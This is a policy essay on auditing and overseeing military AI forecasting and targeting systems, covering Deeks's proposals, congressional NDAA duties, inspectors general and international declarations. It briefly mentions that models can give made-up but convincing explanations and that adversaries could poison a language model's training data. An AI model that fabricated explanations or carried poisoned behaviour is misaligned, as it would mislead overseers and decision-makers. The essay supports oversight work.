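Deeks starts with Congress, which controls spending, passes laws, holds hearings and can delay nominations. An intelligence committee could ask how often the model's past warnings had come true, who set its threshold and what explanation it produced this time. Deeks expects officials who anticipate such questions to want systems that can explain their outputs. Congress could also withhold money until a system reached a set level of accuracy. When Rozenshtein objected that hearings can get past government secrecy but not the opacity of the model itself, Deeks agreed that they probably can't get past that opacity directly.

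Withholding money looks more useful than demanding explanations. Deeks herself warns that a system can generate a made-up explanation that makes sense to a human, so a committee that insists on explanations may get convincing fabrications. Accuracy is harder to fake, as long as the model has issued enough warnings to measure it.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, repeats Deeks's warning that legislators may not know whether analysts used AI to produce a key intelligence report. Legislators may therefore not ask about it. Committees that do gain access often struggle with complex technology. They may also be reluctant to interfere, since both parties see AI as vital to competition with China. Deeks conceded to Rozenshtein that Congress might choose not to act for this reason.

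She expects even less from the courts, which usually defer to the executive on national security and must wait for someone to bring a case. A judge in another kind of case, perhaps a social security dispute, might push developers towards more explainable systems by refusing to accept "I don't know" as the reason for an algorithm's output. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret, could ask how an AI tool contributed to a claim of probable cause. Patel doubts that this court would demand training data and error rates unless Congress told it to. The court rules on surveillance, though, so it would rarely have reason to examine a forecast of war.

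Executive branch lawyers can act much earlier. Before anyone builds a forecasting system, they could ask whether machine learning suits the decision at all, what data the model should use, and whether its definition of "attack" matches the legal one. Deeks doubts that agencies consult lawyers this early, especially when they buy tools from private companies. Lawyers who come in later are on what she calls "cleanup duty", after engineers have already made choices with legal consequences.

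Deeks illustrates this shift of influence from lawyers to engineers with an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked 52 programmers to turn a speed limit into code and apply it to real driving data. One group was told to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a set of detailed specifications. The groups issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers. The programmers had to decide whether three seconds of speeding counted, whether two offences close together were one violation, and whether the weather mattered. Few laws are as clear as a speed limit, and imminence is much vaguer. An engineer who chooses a 30-day window has already partly interpreted it.

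Deeks hypothesizes, though she says she has no direct evidence, that heavy users of AI such as the Defense Department and the CIA will gain power over the State, Justice and Treasury departments. This would matter in a decision about war because diplomats are well placed to judge whether talks could still succeed.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments, with a legal right to see records and interview staff. The Pentagon's inspector general has examined Maven at least twice. Both reports are classified: Department of Defense OIG's *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2019) and Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, completed in February 2026 under the department's new secondary name. The Department of Defense OIG (2024) announced that the later evaluation would assess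 how effectively the agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had integrated Maven into its work and delivered it to the military.

Outsiders can learn that the evaluation led to one recommendation, but not what it was. In June 2026 the inspector general began checking on AI recommendations that were still open, including this one, according to Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). These evaluations come close to audits. But an agency can integrate a system effectively even if many of its target labels are wrong, and the public can't tell whether the evaluators checked the labels. Inspectors general usually rely on interviews and documents, which show who approved a system more readily than why it produced a particular score.

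A whistleblower could reveal that officials had dropped a caveat from an estimate, or that a contractor had exaggerated its accuracy. Deeks hopes that employees of AI companies will report abuses, but she expects AI to make leaks a weaker check. One likely reason is that people have to notice a problem before they can report it, and fewer would realise that a small change to a threshold had doubled the number of alarms than would recognise an illegal order.

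Deeks's less traditional overseers include foreign allies, technology companies, U.S. states and cities, and the public. Allies look like the most promising check on decisions about war. A government that needs an ally's bases or intelligence may have to explain its warning, and the ally may take a stricter view of the law. But allies that supplied some of the data may share its errors. U.S. states and cities have information and infrastructure that federal agencies need, but this gives them little influence over a forecast of a foreign attack. The public can object only to tools it knows about, though Deeks thinks public opinion about unclassified AI may influence what companies build.

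Companies know their own models best, but Patel considers them unlikely to restrain the government, since they promote military AI and warn against regulation. At the panel that Virginia Law Weekly covered, Deeks said she had become more pessimistic about technology companies, which seemed less interested in ethics than when she began the book.

### A presidential signature for high-risk AI

Deeks (2023) bases the main proposal in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* on the American law on covert action, which covers secret operations abroad. Under that law, the president must find that an operation is necessary for an identifiable foreign policy objective, and must tell congressional leaders and the intelligence committees, generally before it begins. Deeks suggests that the president should likewise sign an "AI Determination" before an agency uses a high-risk tool.

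The determination would describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. It would also state that the tool is necessary for national security, that its use would not violate the Constitution or US law, and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Congress would receive notice soon afterwards, and later reports of significant failures and changes. If this took too much of the president's time, Cabinet members could sign for their own departments.

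A signature would make a named person answerable for the tool, and drafting the document would probably involve lawyers from several departments. But the law might not cover risk estimates. Deeks's first examples are systems that could start a conflict or use force autonomously, and a forecast does neither. Her test also includes tools whose exposure could seriously damage diplomatic or military relations, and a model that scores the intentions of a rival or an ally might meet it. Her list of what the document should contain includes neither an error rate nor compliance with international law. A president could therefore approve a forecasting model without anyone having asked whether its warnings are good evidence that an attack is imminent.

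Patel objects that notifying Congress works for separate, identifiable actions, whereas a command system may run all day and produce many outputs. Deeks partly avoids this problem by asking for a signature on the tool rather than on each output. But Congress would then learn only that a forecasting model existed, not that it had estimated a 90% chance of attack that morning.

If Congress can't agree on such a law, Deeks wants it to at least require reports on national security AI. She also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, an interdepartmental review process modelled on those for targeted killings, and an expert oversight board. She wants "radical transparency" about how the military intends to use AI in its decisions, though Patel fears this could produce boilerplate. Patel would add public summaries of the agencies' lists of high-impact AI systems, minimum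 staffing for internal watchdogs, and a way for those watchdogs to communicate directly with congressional committees.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a stronger rule than Deeks's law, which gives Congress only notice. Congress would designate certain uses as protected and ban AI in them until it had approved a detailed plan from the president. Legislators could use this veto better if they understood the plan, so the proposal makes Deeks's permanent expert staff more necessary.

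Rapid progress in AI might also change the problem. Deeks assumed in the book that artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most tasks, was not imminent. Asaf Lubin of Indiana University argued at the Virginia panel that it would arrive soon and that today's assumptions about governance would then fail. Deeks told Rozenshtein that such systems would probably magnify the problem, since the agencies that controlled them would gain power and Congress would understand even less. She thinks much of her advice would still apply.

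### Voting for war on the strength of a score

In August 1964 the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress gave President Johnson open-ended authority to use force. Deeks thinks Congress would probably have refused such broad authority if more legislators and officials had known the truth.

Suppose a president asks Congress to authorise a strike because a classified model puts the chance of attack at 90%. Members can't examine the model, and the 30-day window puts them under pressure to vote quickly. They could still ask how often an attack followed earlier scores of 90%, what counts as an attack, and which evidence would persuade an analyst who had never seen the score. If the administration won't answer, members have good reason to give the number little weight.

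Checking the answers properly takes time, which a crisis may not allow. This is a good argument for examining the model when the government adopts it, as Deeks's proposal would encourage. Members would then at least know its record and weak points before a president used it to ask for war.

The president might not ask Congress first. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities without its authorisation, and to withdraw them within 60 or 90 days if Congress does not then agree. By then a mistaken warning could already have led to war. Automated cyber operations, Deeks's extreme case, could start one before any legislator knew.

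Britain's parliament has even less legal power over the decision. The government can send forces into combat without a vote, although prime ministers have sometimes held one. In August 2013 David Cameron's government wanted to respond to a chemical attack in Syria. It published a letter in which the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian regime was responsible. The House of Commons still rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272, and Cameron accepted the result although no law obliged him to. In April 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria without asking the Commons first.

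Most members of Parliament who voted on military action in Syria in 2013 could read the Joint Intelligence Committee's letter giving its judgement, but not the secret intelligence behind it. Such a letter could easily include a numerical score, which most members would be no more able to check than they were to check "highly likely". Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material, but the law generally bars it from examining ongoing operations.

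### The American overseers since January 2025

Deeks's approach needs overseers who can give unwelcome answers without losing their jobs. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed a group of inspectors general (17, according to CBS News), including those for the Defense and State departments. Eight of them sued, arguing that the law required 30 days' notice to Congress and specific reasons for each removal (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth*). In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes agreed that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again. Unless another court decides otherwise, the law may only delay a president who wants to remove an inspector general.

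Whistleblowers have lost some protection too. WBHM's *Trump administration can remove head of federal watchdog agency, appeals court rules* reports that in 2025, while a lawsuit by the head of the Office of Special Counsel continued, judges let the administration remove him. His office protects federal whistleblowers. Lederman told the Virginia panel that intelligence staff must now "give the president the intel he wants or be fired". If he is right, an analyst who doubts a high risk score that the president likes has a strong reason to keep quiet.

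Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the most senior military lawyers in February 2025, calling them "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) lists the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force among them, while Just Security's *The Armed Forces Need the Military Justice Review Panel* mentions only the Army's and the Air Force's. Government Executive's *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (2026) reports that the administration also assigned about 600 military lawyers to work as immigration judges. In July 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced his retirement nearly a year early, citing personal reasons (Rutledge, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*,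 2026).

Hegseth argues that military lawyers spend too much time on civilian work and should be advising commanders. His March memo, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), recommends that uniformed lawyers handle military operations and the law of armed conflict, and that civilian general counsels handle purchasing. It also requires any changes to preserve the military lawyers' independence under the law. Aaron Brynildson, a former military lawyer, told Defense One that a clearer division of work could help. An unnamed insider suspected the aim was to move decisions towards general counsels, who are political appointees.

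The division could cause a particular problem for AI, because one office would review the contract for a targeting or forecasting model and another would advise on using it. Deeks wants lawyers who understand the law on force to be involved before the government buys or builds a system. Under the memo's division, the uniformed lawyers would be involved that early only if the general counsels invited them.

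Congress has done little to reverse these changes. Government Executive (2026) reported that a House committee voted 31 to 26 against limiting military lawyers to military duties, though a Senate committee's bill would order a study of how their civilian assignments affect readiness and morale. Defense One (2025) describes a text, agreed by House and Senate negotiators, that requires the defense secretary to give Congress reasons for removing a service's top lawyer early, but only after the removal and within five days of it.

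Inspectors general can still be effective. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department might be breaking federal law by cutting back its programme to reduce civilian harm (Stars and Stripes, 2026). *Inspectors General Live!* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes a September report on the Iran war, an effort led by Platte Moring, the Pentagon inspector general whom Trump had appointed. The report confirmed that Iran had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at American bases and described munitions shortages that Hegseth and other officials had denied.

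Goldsmith's main explanation is that Congress required the report by law. When Trump tried to stop similar reports in 2019, the acting inspector general cited the same legal duty and kept publishing them. The duty survived a change of inspector general and a president's objections, which is good evidence for Deeks's emphasis on statutes. But the duty applies only to overseas operations that last more than 60 days, and it concerns their cost and progress. An inspector general could fulfil it without ever examining the estimates that led to the war.

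## The view that legislation should require records, testing and incident reports

An inspector general or an intelligence committee can examine only what an agency has kept. If nobody saved the version of the model that produced a warning, even investigators with security clearances cannot examine it. Supporters of legislation therefore want Congress to make the Pentagon keep records, test its systems and report their failures. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote such duties into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains that this annual law sets policy and authorises funding for most national defence activities.

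### The rules that legislators found wanting

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), that phrase has lacked a clear definition. If an operator approves a target after eight seconds, that may be appropriate for a missile launcher that is already firing and reckless for a building on a city street, but the phrase gives an auditor no way to decide either case. The directive also does not cover decision-support systems, including forecasting models.

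The framework accompanying President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum applied to intelligence agencies as well as the military. Agencies had to keep inventories of their high-impact AI systems, assess the risks, and document any waiver of the rules. They also could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without warning readers of this. That rule would matter if a briefing gave a 90% chance of attack within 30 days but no longer included the source of the estimate.

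The memorandum and framework are no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the 2024 memorandum burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". Agencies may still keep their inventories, but the 2024 rules no longer require them to.

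The American privacy group EPIC complains that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). The memorandum calls for testing and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use, but on most points it orders officials to write rules rather than setting them itself. They had until 3 September 2026 to produce a governance policy, a classified annex and an update of Directive 3000.09, and until 3 October to submit standard testing methods. The directive's 2023 wording may therefore be out of date.

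Some duties survived the change because they are set by statute. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for 2026 contains a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes the waiver policy as a duty to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to Congress. These reports would not include forecasting models, because the directive does not cover them and officials need no waiver to use them.

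### What the Senate committee's text would require

The committee based its text largely on a bill introduced by Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee. The Republican majority accepted that bill, along with large parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The text still supports military AI. The Arms Control Association reports that it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

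The text repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that an auditor could check. Operators must receive enough data to monitor a system, and they must be able to supervise it, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. An auditor could test this by planting a false target during an exercise, ordering the operators to withdraw it, and timing the withdrawal. The auditor might find that an analyst can delete the target from one screen while a copy stays in an air squadron's queue. Anyone with access could run that drill today, but a failure would not breach any clear rule.

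Records would probably change an auditor's work most. The committee wants systems to keep the data and logic behind target selection. Kelly's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would also require records of human operators' actions, and all the records would have to be good enough for a review after an attack. With a log of those actions, an auditor investigating a 99% acceptance rate could see whether operators opened the satellite image, how old it was, and how long they spent on it.

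The "logic" of a neural network is harder to record, but saving the model version and its inputs would at least let an auditor rerun the model with one input changed. Without the saved version, an auditor investigating a past strike would have to test the current software instead of the version used at the time.

The text would also write the directive's existing review process into law and add criteria for testing. Under Kelly's bill, the Pentagon would have to retest an autonomous weapon after any significant software update or change in its operating environment. A declared standard would let an auditor compare a system's actual performance with its declared performance. For example, if a tester runs 300 representative cases and finds no errors, the tester can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would make no errors in 300 cases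 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the auditor then finds errors in 4% of cases in the field, either the test cases were unrepresentative or something has changed since the test.

The committee gives the main testing role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created this post in 1983 so that someone other than the officials buying a weapon would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. The director would have to ensure that systems work as expected "against adaptive adversaries", which for a targeting system should include an enemy who plants decoys. But the director still works for the defense secretary, whose department wants to use the systems.

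Finally, the Pentagon would keep a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Suppose a fault mislabels one building in every 2,000, and each of ten commands reviews 1,000 buildings a month. Each command would see the error about once every two months and might dismiss it as chance. The repository would receive about five reports a month, enough for an auditor to look for a common cause. Kelly's bill would count a wrongly selected target even if nobody attacked it, so investigators could also learn from errors that operators caught.

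The same bill would require the Pentagon to model the repository on aviation safety reporting and let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal. In the American aviation system, NASA collects the reports and removes names before the aviation regulator sees them. The bill lacks this protection and would have the defense secretary run the military repository. An officer who doubts that a report will stay confidential may not file one.

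### A target nomination and a forecast of attack

In one invented case, a targeting system nominates a warehouse as a target, with 83% confidence that it is a drone workshop. An analyst accepts the nomination after 40 seconds, and aircraft destroy the warehouse, which held flour. In a second invented case, a forecasting model estimates a 90% chance of an enemy attack within 30 days, and the government strikes first.

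| Duty | Target nomination | Forecast of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision and termination | A commander can reject the target or call off the strike | Stopping the model does not withdraw a number that leaders have already read |
| Records of target selection | Cover the image, the model's output and, in Kelly's bill, the analyst's actions | Probably do not apply, because a forecast selects no target |
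| Testing | Feasible, with many buildings to test on | Coverage is doubtful, and past attacks are few |
| Incident repository | Covers the wrong label, even without a strike | Might cover a false alarm as unintended behaviour or a near miss |

The duties proposed in the Senate suit the warehouse well, with one important exception. Kelly's bill requires the operational tester to certify only autonomous weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. A system like Maven, which sends its recommendations to people, could go into service without that certificate. But the bill's duties on design and records apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon operates.

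A forecasting model that the Pentagon runs might count as such a capability too, but the duties would cover little of what it does. Kelly's bill defines the use of force as applying "kinetic" force against a target, and its records are meant for reviews after an engagement. In the second case, the Pentagon could therefore have a full record of why it hit each building but none of the estimate that led to the war. If the CIA ran the model, duties placed on the Defense Department would not apply.

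Of these duties, the incident repository is the most likely to cover forecasts, but it suits them poorly. A sound model's 90% warnings should fail one time in ten, so a single 90% warning with no attack is not a malfunction. If three unrelated 90% warnings all failed, an auditor would have good reason to doubt the model, because a sound model would have a one in a thousand chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of producing that result. But the auditor needs to know about every warning, including the ones that came true, and a repository of failures leaves those out. For targets, the selection records supply the missing total. For forecasts, Congress would have to require a separate log of every estimate, with its date, its time window and what happened afterwards.

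Another section of the committee's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), might help. It is headed "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs". If it requires outputs to identify their sources, and if it applies to forecasts, a reader could at least find out which reports the 90% was based on, though not how often the model had been right.

The House committee's version is broader. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on force. The listed uses include operational planning and the development of targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, called this a "big change", and it comes closest to covering risk estimates.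 It would probably cover a forecast that led a command to move its forces, but might not cover one used in a president's decision to go to war if the Pentagon reads "operational" narrowly.

The House language would cover more systems but leave the Pentagon to write the rules for them, while the Senate text sets out duties mostly for weapons and targeting. The strongest law for auditing estimates would combine the House's broader coverage with the Senate's requirements for records.

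### Why put the duties in a statute?

A new president removed the 2024 framework after about 19 months, which suggests one reason to legislate. A defense secretary can also rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly's amendment would effectively override Trump's memorandum by protecting human involvement in lethal decisions. "Override" is a little strong, because the memorandum orders a new directive, not the removal of humans. But a statute would limit what the new directive could allow.

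The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues that many claims about military AI remain untested and that the Pentagon often hides even basic information from Congress. It also asks whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor systems that companies own. That doubt is a good reason to require record-keeping by law, because the duty would give a buyer a reason to demand access to the data in the contract. If a buyer discovers only after a strike that it lacks access, it has to negotiate with a company that may share the blame.

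Companies may also gain from clear duties, since a record can show that the software worked and an official ignored it. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that Congress was responding to fears of legal exposure if autonomous systems killed civilians without a clear human decision-maker. The war in Iran, including the strike on a school in Minab, had made those fears more pressing. In October 2026, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress to put "robust guardrails" in the 2027 act.

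Kelly supported the duties but voted against the whole bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's defiance of Congress over the Iran war. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9.

### Cost, delay and a weakened tester

In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors moved ahead. Delay can also lead to deaths on one's own side, or leave a known fault in place. If engineers wrote an update that warned analysts when a satellite image was more than a year old, a rule requiring a full retest after every significant update might delay it for weeks. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but that the hard part would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the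 technology improved.

This objection is stronger against testing than against record-keeping. Keeping a log does not delay a strike, and storing it costs little compared with the operation it describes. Congress could also match the length of a retest to the change, requiring a short check for a new warning label and a full test for a new way of ranking targets. An emergency exception would address much of the remaining concern if officials had to record each use and test the update afterwards.

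The tester's resources are a more serious problem. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational test office by two-thirds in the same year that the committee wants to give it more work. If the cut reduced the number of systems the office could examine from 30 a year to 10, the other 20 would have to wait or go into service after a superficial check. Waiting would confirm the critics' complaint about delay, and certificates based on superficial checks would mean little. The cut is only a request, but Congress, which sets the office's budget, would undermine the testing requirement if it approved both the new duties and the cut.

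The wording of Kelly's bill also leaves room for evasion. Its design duties apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and several of them only "when appropriate given system design". Some flexibility makes sense, because an operator can't supervise every shot of a system that intercepts incoming missiles. But a contractor could design a system that doesn't allow supervision and then cite that design as the reason for not providing it. The bill would be harder to evade if the Pentagon had to explain each exception to Congress in writing.

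Kelly's bill calls for publishing testing standards on a public website, but the congressional defence committees would receive the findings from the incident repository in classified briefings at least twice a year. The law would give cleared overseers better evidence but would still depend on them to act on it.

### The compromise text of December 2026

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed, based on the Senate committee's bill and the bill that the House passed on 22 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes three sections on testing that bear on the tester's work:

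- Section 212 concerns deputy directors for the operational test office and the availability of annual reports.
- Section 217 concerns a "test and evaluation repository" and regional test hubs. Its heading refers to tests, so it is not evidence that the incident repository survived.
- Section 218 concerns an alternative testing route for certain programmes. It has the same heading as a section of the Senate committee's bill, so that provision survived in some form.

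The Senate committee's bill put its main AI duties outside the title on research and testing, in Section 1647 on autonomous weapons and AI and Section 1653 on human oversight of the use of force. Negotiators may therefore have kept these duties even though they are absent from the compromise's title on research and testing. The sources cited here do not show whether the compromise keeps the duties on supervision, target records and incident reports, or the House's extension of Directive 3000.09.

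Both committees had proposed some form of incident reporting. The House version, Section 1501 in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print Final*, would cover AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This overlap may have made agreement easier. However, Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate more rigid at times. That difference may have made the stricter Senate duties harder to retain.

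The compromise was still a bill on 9 December, when *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) reported on its provisions meant to rein in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The bill also contains the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2027 as a separate division. Congress could use that annual act to require the CIA and other intelligence agencies to log their forecasts of attack.

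## The view that international and outside bodies should have a say

Even if Congress imposed all of these duties, Americans would still do all the checking. A state's lawyers, legislators, inspectors general and weapons testers are part of the state that wants to use force. Suppose a country attacks its neighbour because a model wrongly estimated a 90% chance that the neighbour would attack. The country's voters can punish their government, but many of the dead will be the neighbour's citizens, who had no say in the model, the threshold or the war. On this view, bodies outside the state must therefore do some of the checking.

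Under the UN Charter, war is already other states' business, since a state that claims self-defence must report it to the Security Council. This is one reply to critics who point out that foreigners get no vote on other policies that often harm them, such as tariffs. Fairness aside, outsiders may know something that would correct the estimate, and a government that shows its warning to nobody abroad loses the chance to hear it. For example, a neighbour that moves field hospitals to the border knows why it did so but has reason to lie. A third country with an embassy in the neighbour's capital may also know, and may have no reason to lie.

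### An Australian project on decisions to go to war

Toni Erskine of the Australian National University (ANU) led a research project on AI in decisions to go to war from 2022 to 2025, and ran its two workshops with Steven Miller of Harvard. Australia's defence department paid for it. Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, collects the resulting recommendations in 19 short policy briefs, arranged under four "complications" that the researchers expect AI to bring:

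- AI may displace human judgement, which could upset deterrence and escalate a conflict that nobody intended.
- Automation bias may lead decision-makers to let their own expertise lapse.
- Opaque algorithms may make a decision to use force look less legitimate, both to the public at home and to other states.
- AI may change how governments and armed forces organise themselves, including their chains of command.

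The Australian version acknowledges that this last change could improve decisions as well as degrade them. The shorter version, which Erskine submitted to the UN in response to the General Assembly's 2024 request for views in resolution 79/239, warns of AI "exacerbating organisational decision-making pathologies". The complication about legitimacy most directly supports outside checks, because other states can hardly judge a claim of self-defence if nobody can explain the estimate behind it.

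Only a few of the briefs in Erskine's report deal with auditing. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, two ANU engineers, want trained experts to assess a system's risks and to decide in advance which events should trigger a new assessment. They suggest that an independent regulator could ensure this, perhaps borrowing from the control of nuclear technology. Mitja Sienknecht, a political scientist, proposes an oversight body that would include lawyers, engineers and members of civil society. But this body would advise from within the military's structure, so it would lack an auditor's independence.

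In her brief, Ashley Deeks asks Australia to write contracts that let it see a system's training data and limits, to test systems with close allies, and to be open about its reviews of AI errors. She also wants Australia and its allies to state publicly what standard of care they accept. If a government later claimed it had made a reasonable mistake, outsiders could judge that claim against the stated standard.

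None of these proposals gives a foreign body power over a state's models, and even the regulator would probably be national. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis also warn that specific points on a machine-learning system's decision path "cannot be audited". That is too strong if it means an examiner can learn nothing about those points, since the examiner can still rerun the model with one input changed.

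More of the briefs concern training and deliberation. Erskine wants leaders to learn that these systems produce "data-driven guesses", and wants new international norms on whether, when and how to use the systems in decisions about war. Davis would put senior experts at the centre of such decisions and ban automating them. Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo proposes a "challenge function", meaning staff whose job is to question AI-assisted analysis. They should start in calm times, because it would be hard to set up a new review procedure on day 3 of a 30-day warning. Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen suggests using virtual reality exercises to find out how much time leaders need to reason well.

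The project also includes an objection from Osonde Osoba of RAND, who describes a hypothetical case in which slow accountability procedures weaken deterrence by lengthening the time a state needs to respond. This is another reason to examine the model in peacetime rather than after an alarm.

One of the project's findings suggests that soldiers might welcome outside oversight. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at two American war colleges, varying the features of a military AI system to see which affected their trust. Regulatory oversight increased their trust, particularly when it was international. But this added trust is useful only if the oversight is good. Officers who believe an international body has approved a system may check its outputs less carefully, which would make automation bias worse.

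### The people between developers and users

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026), a paper from the same project, argues that research neglects "integrators", the people who fit a system into an existing organisation. They may be project managers, lawyers, engineers or specialists in how people use software. They have to connect the developer of a forecasting model, who may not know what international law means by an armed attack, with a minister who may not know what a threshold is.

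The paper illustrates what can happen without trained integrators. In March 2025 senior American officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss an attack in Yemen, and accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored the wrong number. The app's encryption worked, but there was a weakness in how officials used the app, which Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have spotted.

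The paper organises the integrator's work under ten "pillars" and applies them to a government that wants to use an off-the-shelf language model in decisions about force. The integrator first asks whether to use the model at all. If the project goes ahead, the integrator investigates the training data, which an adversary could have poisoned by publishing millions of web pages containing the line "never attack country X". Someone also has to log the model's inputs and outputs, explain its limits to users, and arrange a way to shut it down. Before any attack based on the model's advice, several people should independently verify the grounds for attacking. The paper also recommends a restitution policy in case the attack proves unwarranted, one of the few proposals that offers something to the people attacked.

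Good integrators would leave the logs and documentation that a later auditor needs, but they are not auditors. They help install the system, and a minister who dislikes their advice can overrule them or end their contracts. Müller and colleagues recognise this imbalance and propose mandatory training, minimum standards for the job, and accountability rules that work across allied countries. Common rules would also help one ally examine another's records.

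### What the international texts require

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats it as an example of the American preference for non-binding understandings over treaties. More than 50 states have endorsed it, according to Garcia (2026) in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, but they face no penalty for ignoring it. The November 2023 revision says that states should test military AI, train its users, and keep its methods and data open to audit by their own defence personnel, but it doesn't ask them to let anyone else carry out audits.

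Müller and colleagues complain that the declaration does not separate decisions to go to war from decisions made during one, and seems to be written only for the latter. Its definition of military AI does include decision-support systems for defence leaders at all levels, so it could cover a forecast of attack. But the declaration gives states no guidance on how to test such a forecast.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes how support has fallen. The United States, China and about 50 other states endorsed the 2023 "Call to Action" from The Hague. More than 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the 2024 "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul. China did not, mainly because it objected to wording about human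 involvement in decisions on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Neither the United States nor China endorsed "Pathways to Action", from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it there, though *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry, later listed 45.

The Spanish text comes closest to an outside check. It encourages states to share information on how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. A state could therefore disclose that an inspector general reviews its forecasting model, or decide that even this is too sensitive to share. An expert commission linked to the summits had recommended a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts, but RSIS found neither in the final text.

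The UN General Assembly has passed two resolutions on military use of AI. Resolution 79/239 won 165 votes to 2 in November 2024, with the United States in favour. Its successor, resolution 80/58, passed by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025. The UN record lists the United States, Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi as the opponents, and Iran as one of five states that abstained. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran three months later. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports the American explanation that the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

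The resolution requires very little of states. It convened three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, and its only firm duties fall on the staff of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, who must support the exchanges and write a factual summary. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes the exchanges, which took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges and exchanges of information. Russia rejected anything binding, and participants broadly agreed that more talks would be useful but reached no other consensus. Most of the discussion concerned conventional military operations.

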